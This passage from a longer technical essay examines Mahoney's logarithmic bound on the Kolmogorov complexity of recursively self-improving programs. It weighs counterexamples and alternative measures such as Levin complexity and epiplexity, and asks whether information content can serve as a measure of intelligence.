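A more obvious way to get a bound is to ask how much one iteration can add and then multiply by the number of iterations. This needs McCabe's theorem about the complexity of outputs, which Hutter writes as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant, for any computable function f. If x is a program and f is the operation of running it on −1, the rule becomes

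K(Pi+1) ≤ K(Pi) + d,

where d is the number of bits it takes to say "run the following program on −1 and print the result". It does not matter how ingenious the parent is or how long it works.

Adding up the n − 1 steps gives K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + (n − 1)d. If d is 100 bits, this bound allows the millionth program's complexity to exceed the seed's by almost 100 million bits, whereas the proof with the loop allows only 28.6 bits plus a constant.

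Both bounds are correct, but the linear one comes from a description that is longer than necessary. In that description, P4 is "the output on −1 of the output on −1 of the output on −1 of P1", and the millionth program takes 999,999 copies of the same phrase. A shorter description gives the phrase once and the number of times to repeat it, just as print("10"*500000) replaces a string of a million digits. The loop in D does this, and the number of repetitions is the only part of the description that grows.

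This shortcut requires a description of the whole run, but the one-step rule covers only one parent and one child. It treats Pi as an arbitrary program with K(Pi) bits of its own, although Pi is produced from a known seed in a known number of steps.

Limits like this often come up in arguments about self-improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), for example, cites related results by Leonid Levin on how far a computable transformation can increase algorithmic information. It treats them as an upper limit and notes that such limits do not show which method of improvement to use. The same is true of Mahoney's bound, which holds both for a seed that works extremely well and for one that only counts.

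### A parent can write a more complex child

The one-step rule allows a child to be up to d bits more complex than its parent. Mahoney's June message makes a stricter claim, that no machine can output one more complex than itself, which amounts to setting d to zero. If this were true, K(Pn) could never exceed K(P1), and the logarithmic bound would be unnecessary. Yampolskiy's paper nevertheless reports the bound and, a few paragraphs later, lists the stricter claim as a further argument against self-improvement.

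The counterexample is de Blanc's machine with the rising model number, from the thread Mahoney started. A counting argument limits how late the first rise in complexity can come. Suppose model 1 has a K of 1,000. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of 1,000 bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one machine. The models are all different, so at least one of the first 2^1001 has a K above 1,000, and the earliest such model is more complex than its parent.

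With these numbers, the count shows only that complexity must increase by the time the machine has made 2^1001 copies, which no machine will ever do. A closer look at the machine shows that complexity typically starts to rise much sooner.

A short program can read the number n from the code of model n and recover the code of model 1 by setting that number back to 1. So any description of model n is, up to a constant, a description of model 1 and n together. Hutter lists a rule for the complexity of such a pair, called the symmetry of information. Up to a constant, the pair's complexity equals K(model 1) plus the number of bits needed to describe n given the shortest description of model 1.

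That description does not help for most n. A theorem in *Kolmogorov complexity* states that, for any finite set of m numbers and any information supplied in advance, more than half of the numbers need descriptions of at least ⌊log2 m⌋ − 1 bits. Of the numbers up to a million, more than half need at least 18 bits, and more than 99.9 per cent need at least nine.

Most of de Blanc's first million models therefore have a K that exceeds model 1's by at least 18 bits minus a constant. The constant could cancel out the 18 bits, but it stays the same as the number of models grows. For the first 10^80 models, the corresponding figure is 264 bits, which the constant could cancel out only if it were that large. The same reasoning applies to any program that only counts its own successors, such as the four-line Python example.

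De Blanc's argument does not identify the parent whose child is more complex, and no general method can find that parent, because no program can compute K.

### How close the bound is

For most values of n, de Blanc's model n is more complex than model 1 by at least log2 n bits minus a constant. Mahoney's bound allows a difference of up to log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n bits plus a constant. Any bound that holds for all self-improving programs can therefore be lower than Mahoney's by at most 2 log2 log2 n bits plus a constant. At n = 10^80, the 2 log2 log2 n term accounts for 16 of the 282 bits.

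For other improving sequences, a counting argument gives a weaker result. Each program has a lasting lead over all those before it, and no program can have a lasting lead over itself, so no program occurs twice. (Under the weak reading of "improves", two programs may alternate forever, and the argument fails.) Any n different programs have n different shortest descriptions. Fewer than n bit strings are shorter than log2 n bits, rounded down, so at least one of the n programs has a K of at least that many bits. Among the first million programs, for example, at least one has a K of 19 bits or more.

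The highest K among the first n programs thus lies between log2 n, rounded down, and K(P1) + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + C. These bounds differ mainly by K(P1), which is very large for a serious seed. If the seed has a K of a million bits, the counting argument does not show that any later program is more complex than the seed until n reaches about 2^1,000,000.

A sequence may begin by losing information. For example, a seed could carry a million random bits in a comment that doesn't affect what it does, and output a successor without the comment. K would fall by about a million bits in one iteration. The one-step rule allows this because it limits only how much K can rise.

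K cannot stay low forever, because only finitely many programs have a K below any given level and the sequence contains infinitely many different programs. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a system's evolution open-ended if its complexity at any moment is exceeded at some later moment. For measures such as K, a computable system meets this condition exactly when it goes through infinitely many different states. They point out that a program that lists all possible strings in order also meets it, and they suspect that such programs behave much more simply than anything in nature. Their stronger definition also requires that complexity not drop significantly along the way.

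### When information content falls

Any sequence like de Blanc's fails the stronger requirement, at least when K is the measure, because some large numbers have short descriptions. For an arbitrary n around 2^1000, the bound is about 1,020 bits above the seed. But 2^1000 itself can be described by the number 1,000, which takes 19 bits in the code used above, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power, which adds a constant. Program number 2^1000 therefore exceeds the seed by at most 19 bits plus a constant, while most of de Blanc's earlier programs numbered above 2^999 exceed it by close to 1,000 bits.

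The values of n in the table are also round numbers, which can be written briefly. The Python expression 10**80 is six characters, or 48 bits, so program number 10^80 can't be 282 bits more complex than the seed unless the constants are large. The table gives the limit for an arbitrary number of that size, and most such numbers can't be written so briefly.

These falls are gradual in de Blanc's sequence. If you know x, you can describe x + h by adding a description of h, so *Kolmogorov complexity* bounds the difference between K(x) and K(x + h) by twice the number of binary digits in h, plus a constant. Every number within a million of 2^1000 therefore has a K at most about 40 bits above that of 2^1000, plus a constant. On a graph of the bound K(P1) + K(n) + c, each number with a short description would be at the bottom of a wide valley.

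The valleys get deeper as n grows. For a typical number about as large as 2^(2^1000), K is about 2^1000 bits, but K(2^(2^1000)) is only a few bits more than K(2^1000). No program can compute a floor under the valleys that keeps rising, however slowly. *Kolmogorov complexity* proves that K(n) falls below any computable function that never decreases and grows without limit, and that it does so for infinitely many n. This is true even of a function that rises by one bit only when n is squared.

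This result carries over to every self-improving program, because K(Pn) is at most K(n) plus a constant that includes the seed. If f(n) is any such floor, the theorem also applies to f(n)/2, so K(n) is below f(n)/2 infinitely often. For large enough n, the constant is also less than f(n)/2, so K(Pn) is below f(n) infinitely often.

The programs keep improving. Program number 2^1000 has a lasting lead over every earlier program, including those a thousand bits more complex than it is.

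### The total gain and the gain per iteration

The logarithm limits the total gain since the seed, not the gain in each iteration. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Yampolskiy, right after reporting Mahoney's result, mentions a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which effort invested in better thinking brings logarithmic returns in every cycle. If iteration number k added log2 k bits, a million iterations would add about 18.5 million bits. Under Mahoney's bound, the millionth program can have gained at most 28.6 bits plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, that is an average of less than 0.00003 bits per iteration.

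Any particular iteration can be far from the average. One step can add up to d bits, and a later step can remove them. The bound applies only to the difference between the seed and Pn, and a sequence may gain and lose bits many times in between.

The extra bits only specify Pn's position in the sequence. Everything else about Pn follows from the seed, even if computing it takes a very long time.

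Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives a fitting example. A program simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and after a set number of generations it prints the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky says the winner is no more complex than the code that specifies the tournament and the scoring. This is correct up to a constant if the code includes the number of generations, as his does. To print a different organism, one can add its serial number, which takes at most 161 bits plus a constant. The serial number only identifies the organism, whose body is determined entirely by the rules of the simulation.

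*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to the universe. If the universe is deterministic and has made about 10^123 computational steps since the Big Bang, it has produced only about 400 bits of information. Those bits are a time stamp that, together with the starting state and the laws of physics, specifies the entire present state of the universe.

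## Information content as the measure of intelligence

The logarithmic bound limits K, which is a number of bits. To get from there to a limit on intelligence takes an argument with two premises:

1. The information content of Pn grows at most logarithmically in n.
2. A program's intelligence, or its knowledge, is its information content.

If both premises are true, the intelligence or knowledge of Pn also grows at most logarithmically. The proof in the last section establishes the first, so the argument depends on the second.

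The argument needs only a weaker form of the second premise. The conclusion follows even if K only sets an upper limit on intelligence, so that a program with few bits can't be very intelligent but a program with many bits may be stupid. The distinction matters because some objections refute the claim that K measures intelligence but not the claim that K limits it.

### From information to knowledge

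Equating information content with K is only a definition. Mahoney had already adopted it in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), which refers to the "information content, or Kolmogorov complexity" of a string. Yampolskiy introduces knowledge when he reports the bound, adding that it implies "a very limited amount of knowledge gain would be possible in practice". He gives no argument for moving from bits to knowledge, and it is unclear from his sentence whether the conclusion is his or Mahoney's.

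Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy treats the premise as unsettled. He writes that we measure a system's intelligence by the problems it can solve, and he would approximate it with IQ tests adapted to machines. He leaves open how a system's intelligence relates to the minimum size of its source code. He also suggests that, if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems that reach it will keep shrinking their code to gain speed until they find the smallest program that intelligent. Their information content would then fall or stay level while their intelligence remained at its maximum.

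Mahoney's later views also don't fit a single scale such as K, which assigns each program one number. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) writes that prediction measures intelligence, but also that intelligence is "not a point on a line", since computers have long been smarter than humans on some tests.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

Mahoney connected intelligence with information theory through data compression. A good compressor gives short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones, so it has to estimate how likely each string is. For English, this means giving a higher probability to "roses are red" than to "roses are rod", which takes knowledge of the language and the world. Mahoney argued in 2006 that a machine able to compute the probability of any string as people implicitly do could answer any question as a person would, and so pass the Turing test. The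 Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, rests on similar reasoning. Its FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, argues that a program that compresses this text better than a human will also predict better, and so should be smarter.

For agents that act as well as predict, Mahoney cites a 2000 proof by Hutter. Hutter proved that when an agent pursues a reward in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate, its best policy is to assume that the shortest program consistent with all its observations controls the environment.

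In all these cases, the relevant K is that of the text or the environment. A good compressor finds a short description of that data, and its own information content counts against it. Mahoney's benchmark scores each entry by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, and the lowest total wins. Without this rule, a contestant could store the whole text in the program and submit an empty file.

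Compression nevertheless gives some support for treating K as a ceiling. Suppose Pn can compress and decompress a text x. Anyone with Pn and the compressed file can recover x, so K(x) is at most K(Pn) plus the size of the file, plus a constant. The file therefore can't be much smaller than K(x) − K(Pn).

Mahoney estimated that English text contains about one bit of information per character, so the gigabyte of Wikipedia contains about 10^9 bits. If the seed has 10^7 bits, his figure for the genetic information behind a human brain, no compressed file can be smaller than about 990 million bits, minus a constant. The millionth successor can reduce this minimum by at most another 28.6 bits plus a constant.

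But the seed's compressed file may start far above the minimum size. If the seed needs two bits per character, the file is two billion bits long. Its successors could halve that by searching the text for patterns more cleverly, with hardly any rise in K, and this would be an enormous improvement on the benchmark.

### Legg's theorem on universal prediction

The best argument for the second premise is a theorem that Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considered programs that receive an endless sequence of bits one at a time and predict each bit before it arrives. A program learns a sequence if, after some point, it predicts every bit correctly. There is no limit on how long it can take to compute each prediction. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every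 sequence of complexity up to m must itself have a K of about m or more.

For any predictor p, there is a program that runs p on the bits printed so far, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats this forever. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, for some constant c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to m, this sequence must be more complex than m, because p fails to learn it. K(p) must therefore be greater than m − c.

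Call the highest such m the predictor's universal level. If the programs in an improving sequence are predictors, Legg's theorem and Mahoney's bound together limit the universal level of Pn to

K(P1) + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + a constant.

Ignoring the constant, a successor whose universal level is 1,000 bits above the seed's K can't appear before about iteration 2^980. This is a logarithmic limit on one kind of ability, and it holds whether or not intelligence is equated with information.

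However, it is only an upper limit. Legg also showed that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. It makes about half a million mistakes and then no more, although the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. A predictor needs a high K only if it must learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

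Nor does a high K guarantee a high universal level. Legg proved that some predictor with a K of about m does reach level m. One way to build it is to store h, the number of programs of up to m bits that go on printing bits for ever. After seeing k bits, the predictor does the following:

1. It runs all programs of up to m bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
2. Among those h programs, it picks the first, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the k bits seen so far.
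3. It guesses that program's next bit.

Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs reach it. The predictor discards each wrong program when its output first differs from the sequence, and eventually follows one that stays correct forever.

Writing h takes at most m + 1 bits, but no program can compute it for every m. A predictor that stores a different number of the same length can have an equally high K, but if that number is too large, the predictor eventually waits forever for programs that will never print another bit. A predictor therefore needs both enough bits and the correct bits to reach level m.

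Learning every sequence up to a given level is far more than people ask of an intelligent system, though one can defend the theorem's relevance by defining general intelligence as coping with any environment, which is how Mahoney described Hutter's agent. Mahoney's 2006 paper describes a string of 10^9 zero bytes, encrypted with the standard cipher AES under the key "foobar". A short program can produce the encrypted string, but the string looks random to anyone without the key, and compressing it would mean guessing the key or breaking the cipher. A predictor with a high universal level must learn every sequence of this kind, including those with keys that are much harder to guess.

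Nobody faults a scientist for being unable to do this. She has limited time, unlike Legg's predictors, but Legg says that his result extends to complexity measures that take running time into account.

Legg's paper also shows that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of powerful predictors. The theorem states that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A self-improving program that accepts only successors it can prove to be better may therefore have to reject some that are better.

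### The halting problem

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* examines a related argument about telling whether a program will halt. No program can do this in general, but a solver may give the right answer for every program up to a certain size, which is at most the solver's own complexity plus a constant. The counterexample is again a program that contains the solver. It runs the solver on itself and then does the opposite of the solver's answer. The solver is therefore wrong about this program, which is only slightly longer than the solver.

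According to the argument against self-improvement, a system must become more complex to solve the halting problem for larger programs, but a closed system can't become more complex, or can do so only logarithmically under Mahoney's correction. So it can't get better at this problem without outside help.

Yudkowsky calls the crucial step a non sequitur. Even if solving all cases up to size N takes a complexity of about N, a more complex system doesn't necessarily solve more cases, and a system may improve a great deal before it reaches the limit set by its complexity. He would expect a Turing machine with 500 states (roughly, 500 rows in its table of rules) to fall far short of solving all cases up to 500 states, and he would be astonished if one solved all cases up to 50.

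A supporter of the argument can reply that the limit still exists, and Yudkowsky agrees. He accepts that a self-improving mind without senses should never be able to work out Busy Beaver(100), the longest time that a 100-state machine can run on a blank tape before halting. Anyone who knew this number could run a 100-state machine for that long to find out whether it ever halts.

But this ceiling is so high that a program could outdo every mathematician who has ever lived and still be far below it. Yudkowsky guesses that even a human civilisation with infinite space and time would not agree on any Busy Beaver number beyond about the twentieth.

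### Coin tosses in the code

K can't serve as a scale of intelligence, because random noise raises K without making a program more intelligent. Suppose each program copies itself, tosses a coin 100 times, and adds the results to its successor's code as a comment, which the machine ignores. The millionth program carries about 100 million random bits. Since random bits almost never have a much shorter description, its K is almost certainly at least about 100 million, ten times Mahoney's estimate of the genetic information behind a human brain. Yet it gives the same output as the first program on every ordinary input. Yudkowsky makes the same point, remarking that a person could raise their complexity by swallowing "a bucket of random bits".

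This program doesn't count as self-improving under Mahoney's definitions, because its successors never score higher and the coin tosses are outside input. But excluding such programs doesn't make K a better sign of intelligence. As the proof showed, the bits that a closed sequence gains only specify the successor's position in the sequence, which is no more useful to the program than a comment full of coin tosses.

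It would be better for the defender to count only information about something in particular. Write K(x | P) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read P. If P contains useful information about x, then K(x | P) is much smaller than K(x). Noise in P makes almost no difference, unless x happens to depend on that noise. The reasoning behind Mahoney's bound still works, because anyone with the seed and n can compute Pn:

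K(x | P1) ≤ K(x | Pn) + K(n) + c.

If x is some fact about the world and the seed lacks a thousand bits of it, the seed's nth successor, Pn, still lacks at least 1000 − (K(n) + c) bits. If the sequence tried every possibility in turn, some successor would contain the right thousand bits, but only a person who already knew x could tell which one.

A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* illustrates this with a coin toss. The post answers a Twitter user, Anton, who had argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. The commenter accepts that someone who can't see how a coin landed can't build a more intelligent successor that knows. But the commenter denies that people who expect recursive self-improvement assume otherwise. They expect an AI to draw more conclusions from what it already knows, study data it hasn't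 yet read, and carry out more plans.

Yampolskiy's phrase "knowledge gain" is therefore accurate if "knowledge" means facts that can't be worked out from the seed. A closed sequence gains almost no such knowledge, but it may still become more intelligent, because much of intelligence consists of working things out.

### Large abilities from few bits

The measure K(x | P) largely misses discoveries made by search, as Mahoney's encrypted file shows. Suppose the seed contains the file and a description of the cipher. A program that tries every key of six lowercase letters, about 309 million of them, will find the key "foobar". Its successor can then replace a billion bytes of apparent noise with a few lines of code. Most people would call this a discovery, but K(x | P) is very small because a short search program could always have produced the key from the seed.

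In the June 2008 discussion, McCabe raised a similar objection about hardware. He pointed out that the K of a billion PCs is probably within a few orders of magnitude of the K of one PC, although a billion PCs can do far more. If the PCs are identical, the difference is tiny, because adding "a billion copies of this PC" barely lengthens the description of one.

One reply is that a billion identical PCs contain no more knowledge than one. This is reasonable, but it means that information content, K, measures knowledge rather than intelligence. Mahoney himself argued for self-improvement partly by citing hardware upgrades, yet doubling a computer's memory and speed adds almost nothing to its K.

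Yudkowsky takes the objection to an extreme. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, develops science, spreads between galaxies and shares its discoveries for trillions of years or more. The whole civilisation, including everything it has learned, has a K of about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program has a far higher K, because singling out one human brain takes many more bits. Yudkowsky asks whether the "complex" person or the "simple" civilisation would be more powerful.

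A defender of K might answer that a useful successor would be one mind from that civilisation, and that specifying which one would take a great many bits. But the successor could equally be the program that runs the whole civilisation, which doesn't need those extra bits. A stronger reply is that nobody has such a program and that running it would take more computation than anyone will ever have, but this concerns running time, which K doesn't measure.

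K may even fall as programs improve. Anton defined intelligence as correct prediction and assumed that a better predictor must have a higher K. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers that an ideal reasoner may need only a short program. The program would contain a rule that gives simpler explanations more weight, a way to revise those weights as evidence comes in, and a method of approximation to keep the calculation possible. A flawed reasoner can need a much longer description, because it may err differently for each set of observations, and a full description has to include all those errors.

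A comment on the post gives an example. One program predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon by storing a hundred data points and drawing straight lines between them. A second program stores the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes the parabola. The second needs less data and predicts better.

Other commenters tried to repair Anton's argument by assuming that the first program is the shortest one with its level of accuracy. A more accurate program then can't be shorter, since it would also meet the lower standard. But as one commenter replied, a seed program written by people is unlikely to be the shortest that does its job. It could get shorter and better for a long time before the assumption applied.

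### How the goal score and K come apart

Mahoney's model measures performance by a goal score, and a small change to the earlier four-line Python program shows that this score differs from K. The original program prints i × t and adds 1 to i in each successor. Replacing both occurrences of i*t with 2**i*t makes it print 2^i × t. At t = 1,000, the first three programs then score 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and each later score is double the one before, as long as the program finishes in time.

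The new program is self-improving in Mahoney's sense. For large enough t, each successor finishes its calculation and scores twice as much as its parent, so it has a lasting lead. The change lengthens the seed by six characters. Apart from that, the logarithmic bound is the same as before, because a successor still differs from the seed only in its serial number.

Any increasing computable function can replace 2^i. The table lists three versions of the program and shows the factor by which each multiplies t and by how many bits its K can exceed the seed's, omitting the constant.

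| i | Original program | With 2^i | With 2^(2^i) | Most bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | a number with about 3.8 × 10^29 digits | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 | a number with about 3.2 × 10^300 digits | 16.6 |

The goal score can therefore grow arbitrarily fast while K stays within the same logarithmic limit. When the seed discards a comment of a million random bits, its successor has a much lower K but may score higher.

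There are two ways to object to this example. One is to set a fixed deadline. A program can print at most one digit per step, so it can't print a number with more than 1,000 digits by t = 1,000. In the version with 2^i, every program after about the 3,300th, and probably many before it, fails to finish by then and scores 0. The table assumes that t is large enough, and no computer will ever run for the number of steps that the larger factors in the 2^(2^i) column require. This objection is correct, but it limits the scores by running time without using K.

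The defender can also argue that printing large numbers isn't intelligence, so a fast-growing score on this goal proves nothing about serious goals. That is also fair, but Mahoney's bound holds for every goal function, and it implies a limit on performance only where better performance requires more information. The defender has to show that the goal in question meets this condition.

To make this precise, choose any scale of ability and let k(s) be the lowest K of any program with an ability of at least s. Since K(Pn) can't be less than k(s) for the ability s that Pn has, Mahoney's bound gives

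k(s) ≤ K(P1) + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + C.

The faster k rises, the more this limits s. For universal prediction, Legg's results show that k(s) is about s, so ability beyond the seed's K can grow only logarithmically. For the Python programs, let s be the factor by which a program multiplies t. Then k(s) is roughly the lowest K of any whole number at least as large as s. This eventually rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, so the bound permits almost any rate of growth.

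For some goals, k doesn't rise at all. One is factoring, which Mahoney had considered as a test for successors. A Python program of fewer than a hundred characters can factor every whole number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. If ability means the size of the numbers a program can eventually factor, this program has no upper limit, and a successor needs no more information to match it but can still be better by finishing sooner.

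## Running time, iterations and the size of the seed

Mahoney compares two programs at the same time limit, so a program can improve on another by doing the same work sooner. Suppose P waits 999 steps before each step of work, and Q is the same program without the waiting. Q gets as far in a thousand steps as P does in a million, and if every step of work raises the score, Q's score stays ahead of P's. But the two texts differ only in the few characters that make P wait, so K(P) and K(Q) are almost the same. Writing 10**100 in place of 999 makes P four characters longer, and P then never reaches its first step of work on any machine anyone could build.

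### The running-time objection

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* mentions running time only in a parenthesis, as something that Kolmogorov complexity (K) leaves out and that a self-improving program would try to reduce. One comment on the post makes running time the main objection to Anton's argument, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero has nearly the same K after one game of self-play as after 10^20 games, because only about four characters of source code, which give the number of games, are different. But the version that has played 10^20 games is far better for anyone who wants to play Go now, since the other version would need about three million years to catch up at a million games a second.

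The same commenter also describes what K leaves out in another way. If one AI builds a second and the second does X, then in a sense the first AI did X by building the second, but that is an odd way to talk when the second AI actually exists and is running. Another commenter reduces Anton's argument to the claim that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, so building them is pointless. But the machine, once built, may run much faster than the simulation.

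Denis had made a related point on the SL4 list in October 2008. He wrote that in the problems programmers face most often, a small program already defines the solution completely but needs too much time and memory to run. Every answer then has low Kolmogorov complexity from the start, and the programmer's work is to get the answer in time.

This affects the step from information content to intelligence, but not the proof of the logarithmic bound. An obvious fix is to replace K with a measure that accounts for running time.

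### Levin complexity

There are two standard ways to do this, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define both. One can fix a time limit in advance and count only programs that finish within it. Or one can let the time vary and charge for it, which is what Leonid Levin's measure does:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t, rounded up, for any program p that outputs x within t steps.

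Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Suppose a program of 100 bits prints some string in 2^60 steps, and another of 130 bits prints it in 2^10 steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 160 for the first and 140 for the second, so the string's Kt is at most 140, although its K is at most 100.

There are good reasons to use the logarithm of the running time. One, given in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), is that changing the universal machine may multiply all running times by a constant, which adds a constant to the logarithm, just as changing the language adds a constant to the program's length. Another is that in a blind search, each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and each doubling of the time limit doubles the work on each program, so the two should count equally.

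*Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (Krajíček, 2021) makes this precise for programs that look for proofs in logic. Its search tries all combinations of program and time limit for which the program's length plus the logarithm of the time limit is 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, until one produces a valid proof. If the lowest Kt of any proof, given the statement to be proved, is i, the search takes at most 2^(a·i) steps for some constant a. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find something by trying everything. Because every run has a time limit, a similar search can compute Kt itself, whereas no program can compute K.

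### The revised bound

Let T be the total number of steps that D, the program from the proof of the logarithmic bound, takes to produce Pn. Then

Kt(Pn) ≤ |P1| + log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + log2 T + C.

The seed's actual length, |P1|, replaces K(P1) because the shortest program that outputs the seed might take longer than the age of the universe to run. That would affect Kt but not K, so it is safer to quote the seed in full. C includes the bits that mark where the seed ends. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* has a general inequality of this kind, in which the logarithm of a program's running time limits what the program can add to its input.

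How fast the right-hand side grows depends on how long the iterations take. If each one takes s steps, T is about s × n, and log2 T is log2 s + log2 n. The limit then rises by about 2 log2 n in all, so it still grows logarithmically. If each iteration takes twice as long as the one before, T is about s × 2^(n−1), and its logarithm rises by one with every iteration. Kt can then grow linearly. The table shows how far Kt(Pn) can exceed |P1|, leaving out C, when the first iteration takes 10^12 steps.

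| n | Every iteration takes 10^12 steps | Each iteration takes twice as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.8 | 55.6 |
| 100 | 58.6 | 151.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.4 | 1,055.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 88.4 | about 1,000,067 |

Most of the entries in the last column are unattainable in practice. On a machine that runs 10^12 steps a second, the first iteration takes one second, but P60 would appear after about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

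The middle column also needs a qualification, because no fixed limit on the time per iteration can hold for ever. Krajíček notes that writing a string takes at least as many steps as the string has bits, so a program limited to s steps can't write a successor longer than s bits. There are only finitely many programs of at most s bits, and an improving sequence never repeats one. This hardly changes the result, because growth stays logarithmic as long as the time per iteration grows no faster than some power of n. For example, if it grows like n³, T grows like n⁴, and log2 T grows like 4 log2 n.

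These are all upper bounds, and a sequence can run for a long time and still stay far below them. If each successor of the four-line Python program counts to 2^i before it prints the next program, the time per iteration doubles, so the bound permits Kt to grow linearly. But one can write the nth program directly by putting n in its first line, which takes hardly any time, so its Kt grows only logarithmically.

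The argument that the bound is nearly tight for K used the symmetry of information, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that this property fails in general for time-bounded versions of K. A direct construction can show instead that some sequences reach linear growth. Let x be the first string of n bits, in numerical order, whose Kt is at least n. Such a string exists because a Kt below n requires a program of fewer than n bits, and there are fewer such programs than strings of n bits. We can find x by running all these programs for as long as a Kt below n permits and crossing off what they print. This takes about n × 2^(n−1) steps, or a little over ten million when n is 20, plus some bookkeeping.

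If each Pn in the Python sequence includes this string as a comment, Kt(Pn) is at least n minus a logarithmic term. K(Pn) stays within the logarithmic bound, since n alone determines the comment. The comment does not improve the program's score, so a high Kt is no better a sign of intelligence than a high K.

The revised bound also becomes tight again when measured against total computation. Every iteration takes at least one step, so n is at most T, and Kt(Pn) can exceed |P1| by no more than 2 log2 T + 2 log2 log2 T + C. If T is 10^123, the estimated number of steps the universe has computed since the Big Bang, the excess is at most about 835 bits plus C. Levin complexity does reflect the difference the commenter had in mind in the AlphaZero example, but going from one game to 10^20 games adds only about 66 bits to the time term.

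Kt(Pn) accounts for the time it takes to produce the text of Pn, but not the time Pn takes to do its job. The waiting program P and its faster version Q both have short texts that a machine can print immediately, so their Kt is almost the same. To see that Q is better, one has to compare their goal scores at a deadline.

### Information for an observer with limited time

A more recent proposal, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, starts from the observer who has to learn from the data. One of its main puzzles is AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, and the program uses no human games, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Measured by K, the network contains almost no information beyond the short program that produced it. The paper attributes this result to the assumption that the observer has unlimited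 time.

Its own measure is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Choose a time limit, and consider all programs M that can, within that limit, give the probability of any possible data set and also generate samples. Data of probability p take about log2(1/p) bits to encode. Now pick the M for which this total is smallest:

|M| + the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using M.

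The first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic process that can increase the second term. It stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The K and Kt of the output stay close to the length of the key. But the paper proves that for an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a power of the length of the data), the entropy rises by almost the full difference in length between output and key. The epiplexity stays near zero because such an observer can learn nothing from the output. The theorem assumes the standard cryptographic conjecture that pseudorandom generators exist.

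For structure, the evidence is mostly experimental. The paper trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that change step by step. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Three rules of the same size gave very different results:

- Under rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, and both measures were low.
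- Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity very low.
- Under rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

K hardly distinguishes these cases, since in each of them the first row, the rule and the number 48 determine the last row.

In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others could work through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better with a much simpler program, probably by applying the rule repeatedly. So an observer with little time may need a longer program than one with plenty. A successor in Mahoney's model could improve in the same way, by storing patterns that its ancestors would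 have had to work out each time.

Epiplexity may also lack the limit on how much K can rise in a single step. The paper describes this as likely, even if the observer has more time than the program that generated the data. One of its experiments used sequences of symbols drawn from a random table of probabilities, with part of the table hidden from the model. The model learned to estimate the hidden part from the sequence, although the program that generated the data did no estimation.

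This is still a conjecture. The paper does prove that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. It calls this a very modest amount of structure, well below what it reports for natural data. Its figures for actual data are estimates based on trained networks, and it warns that the structure a model learns may be useless for a particular task.

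Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, discusses a simulator of financial crises from which a risk model can learn a great deal. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can fall sharply. In Mahoney's setting, a person who has the seed and enough time to run it is in a similar position to the model with the code. The later programs may contain much that is new to someone who lacks the seed or the time to run it.

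### Iterations and calendar time

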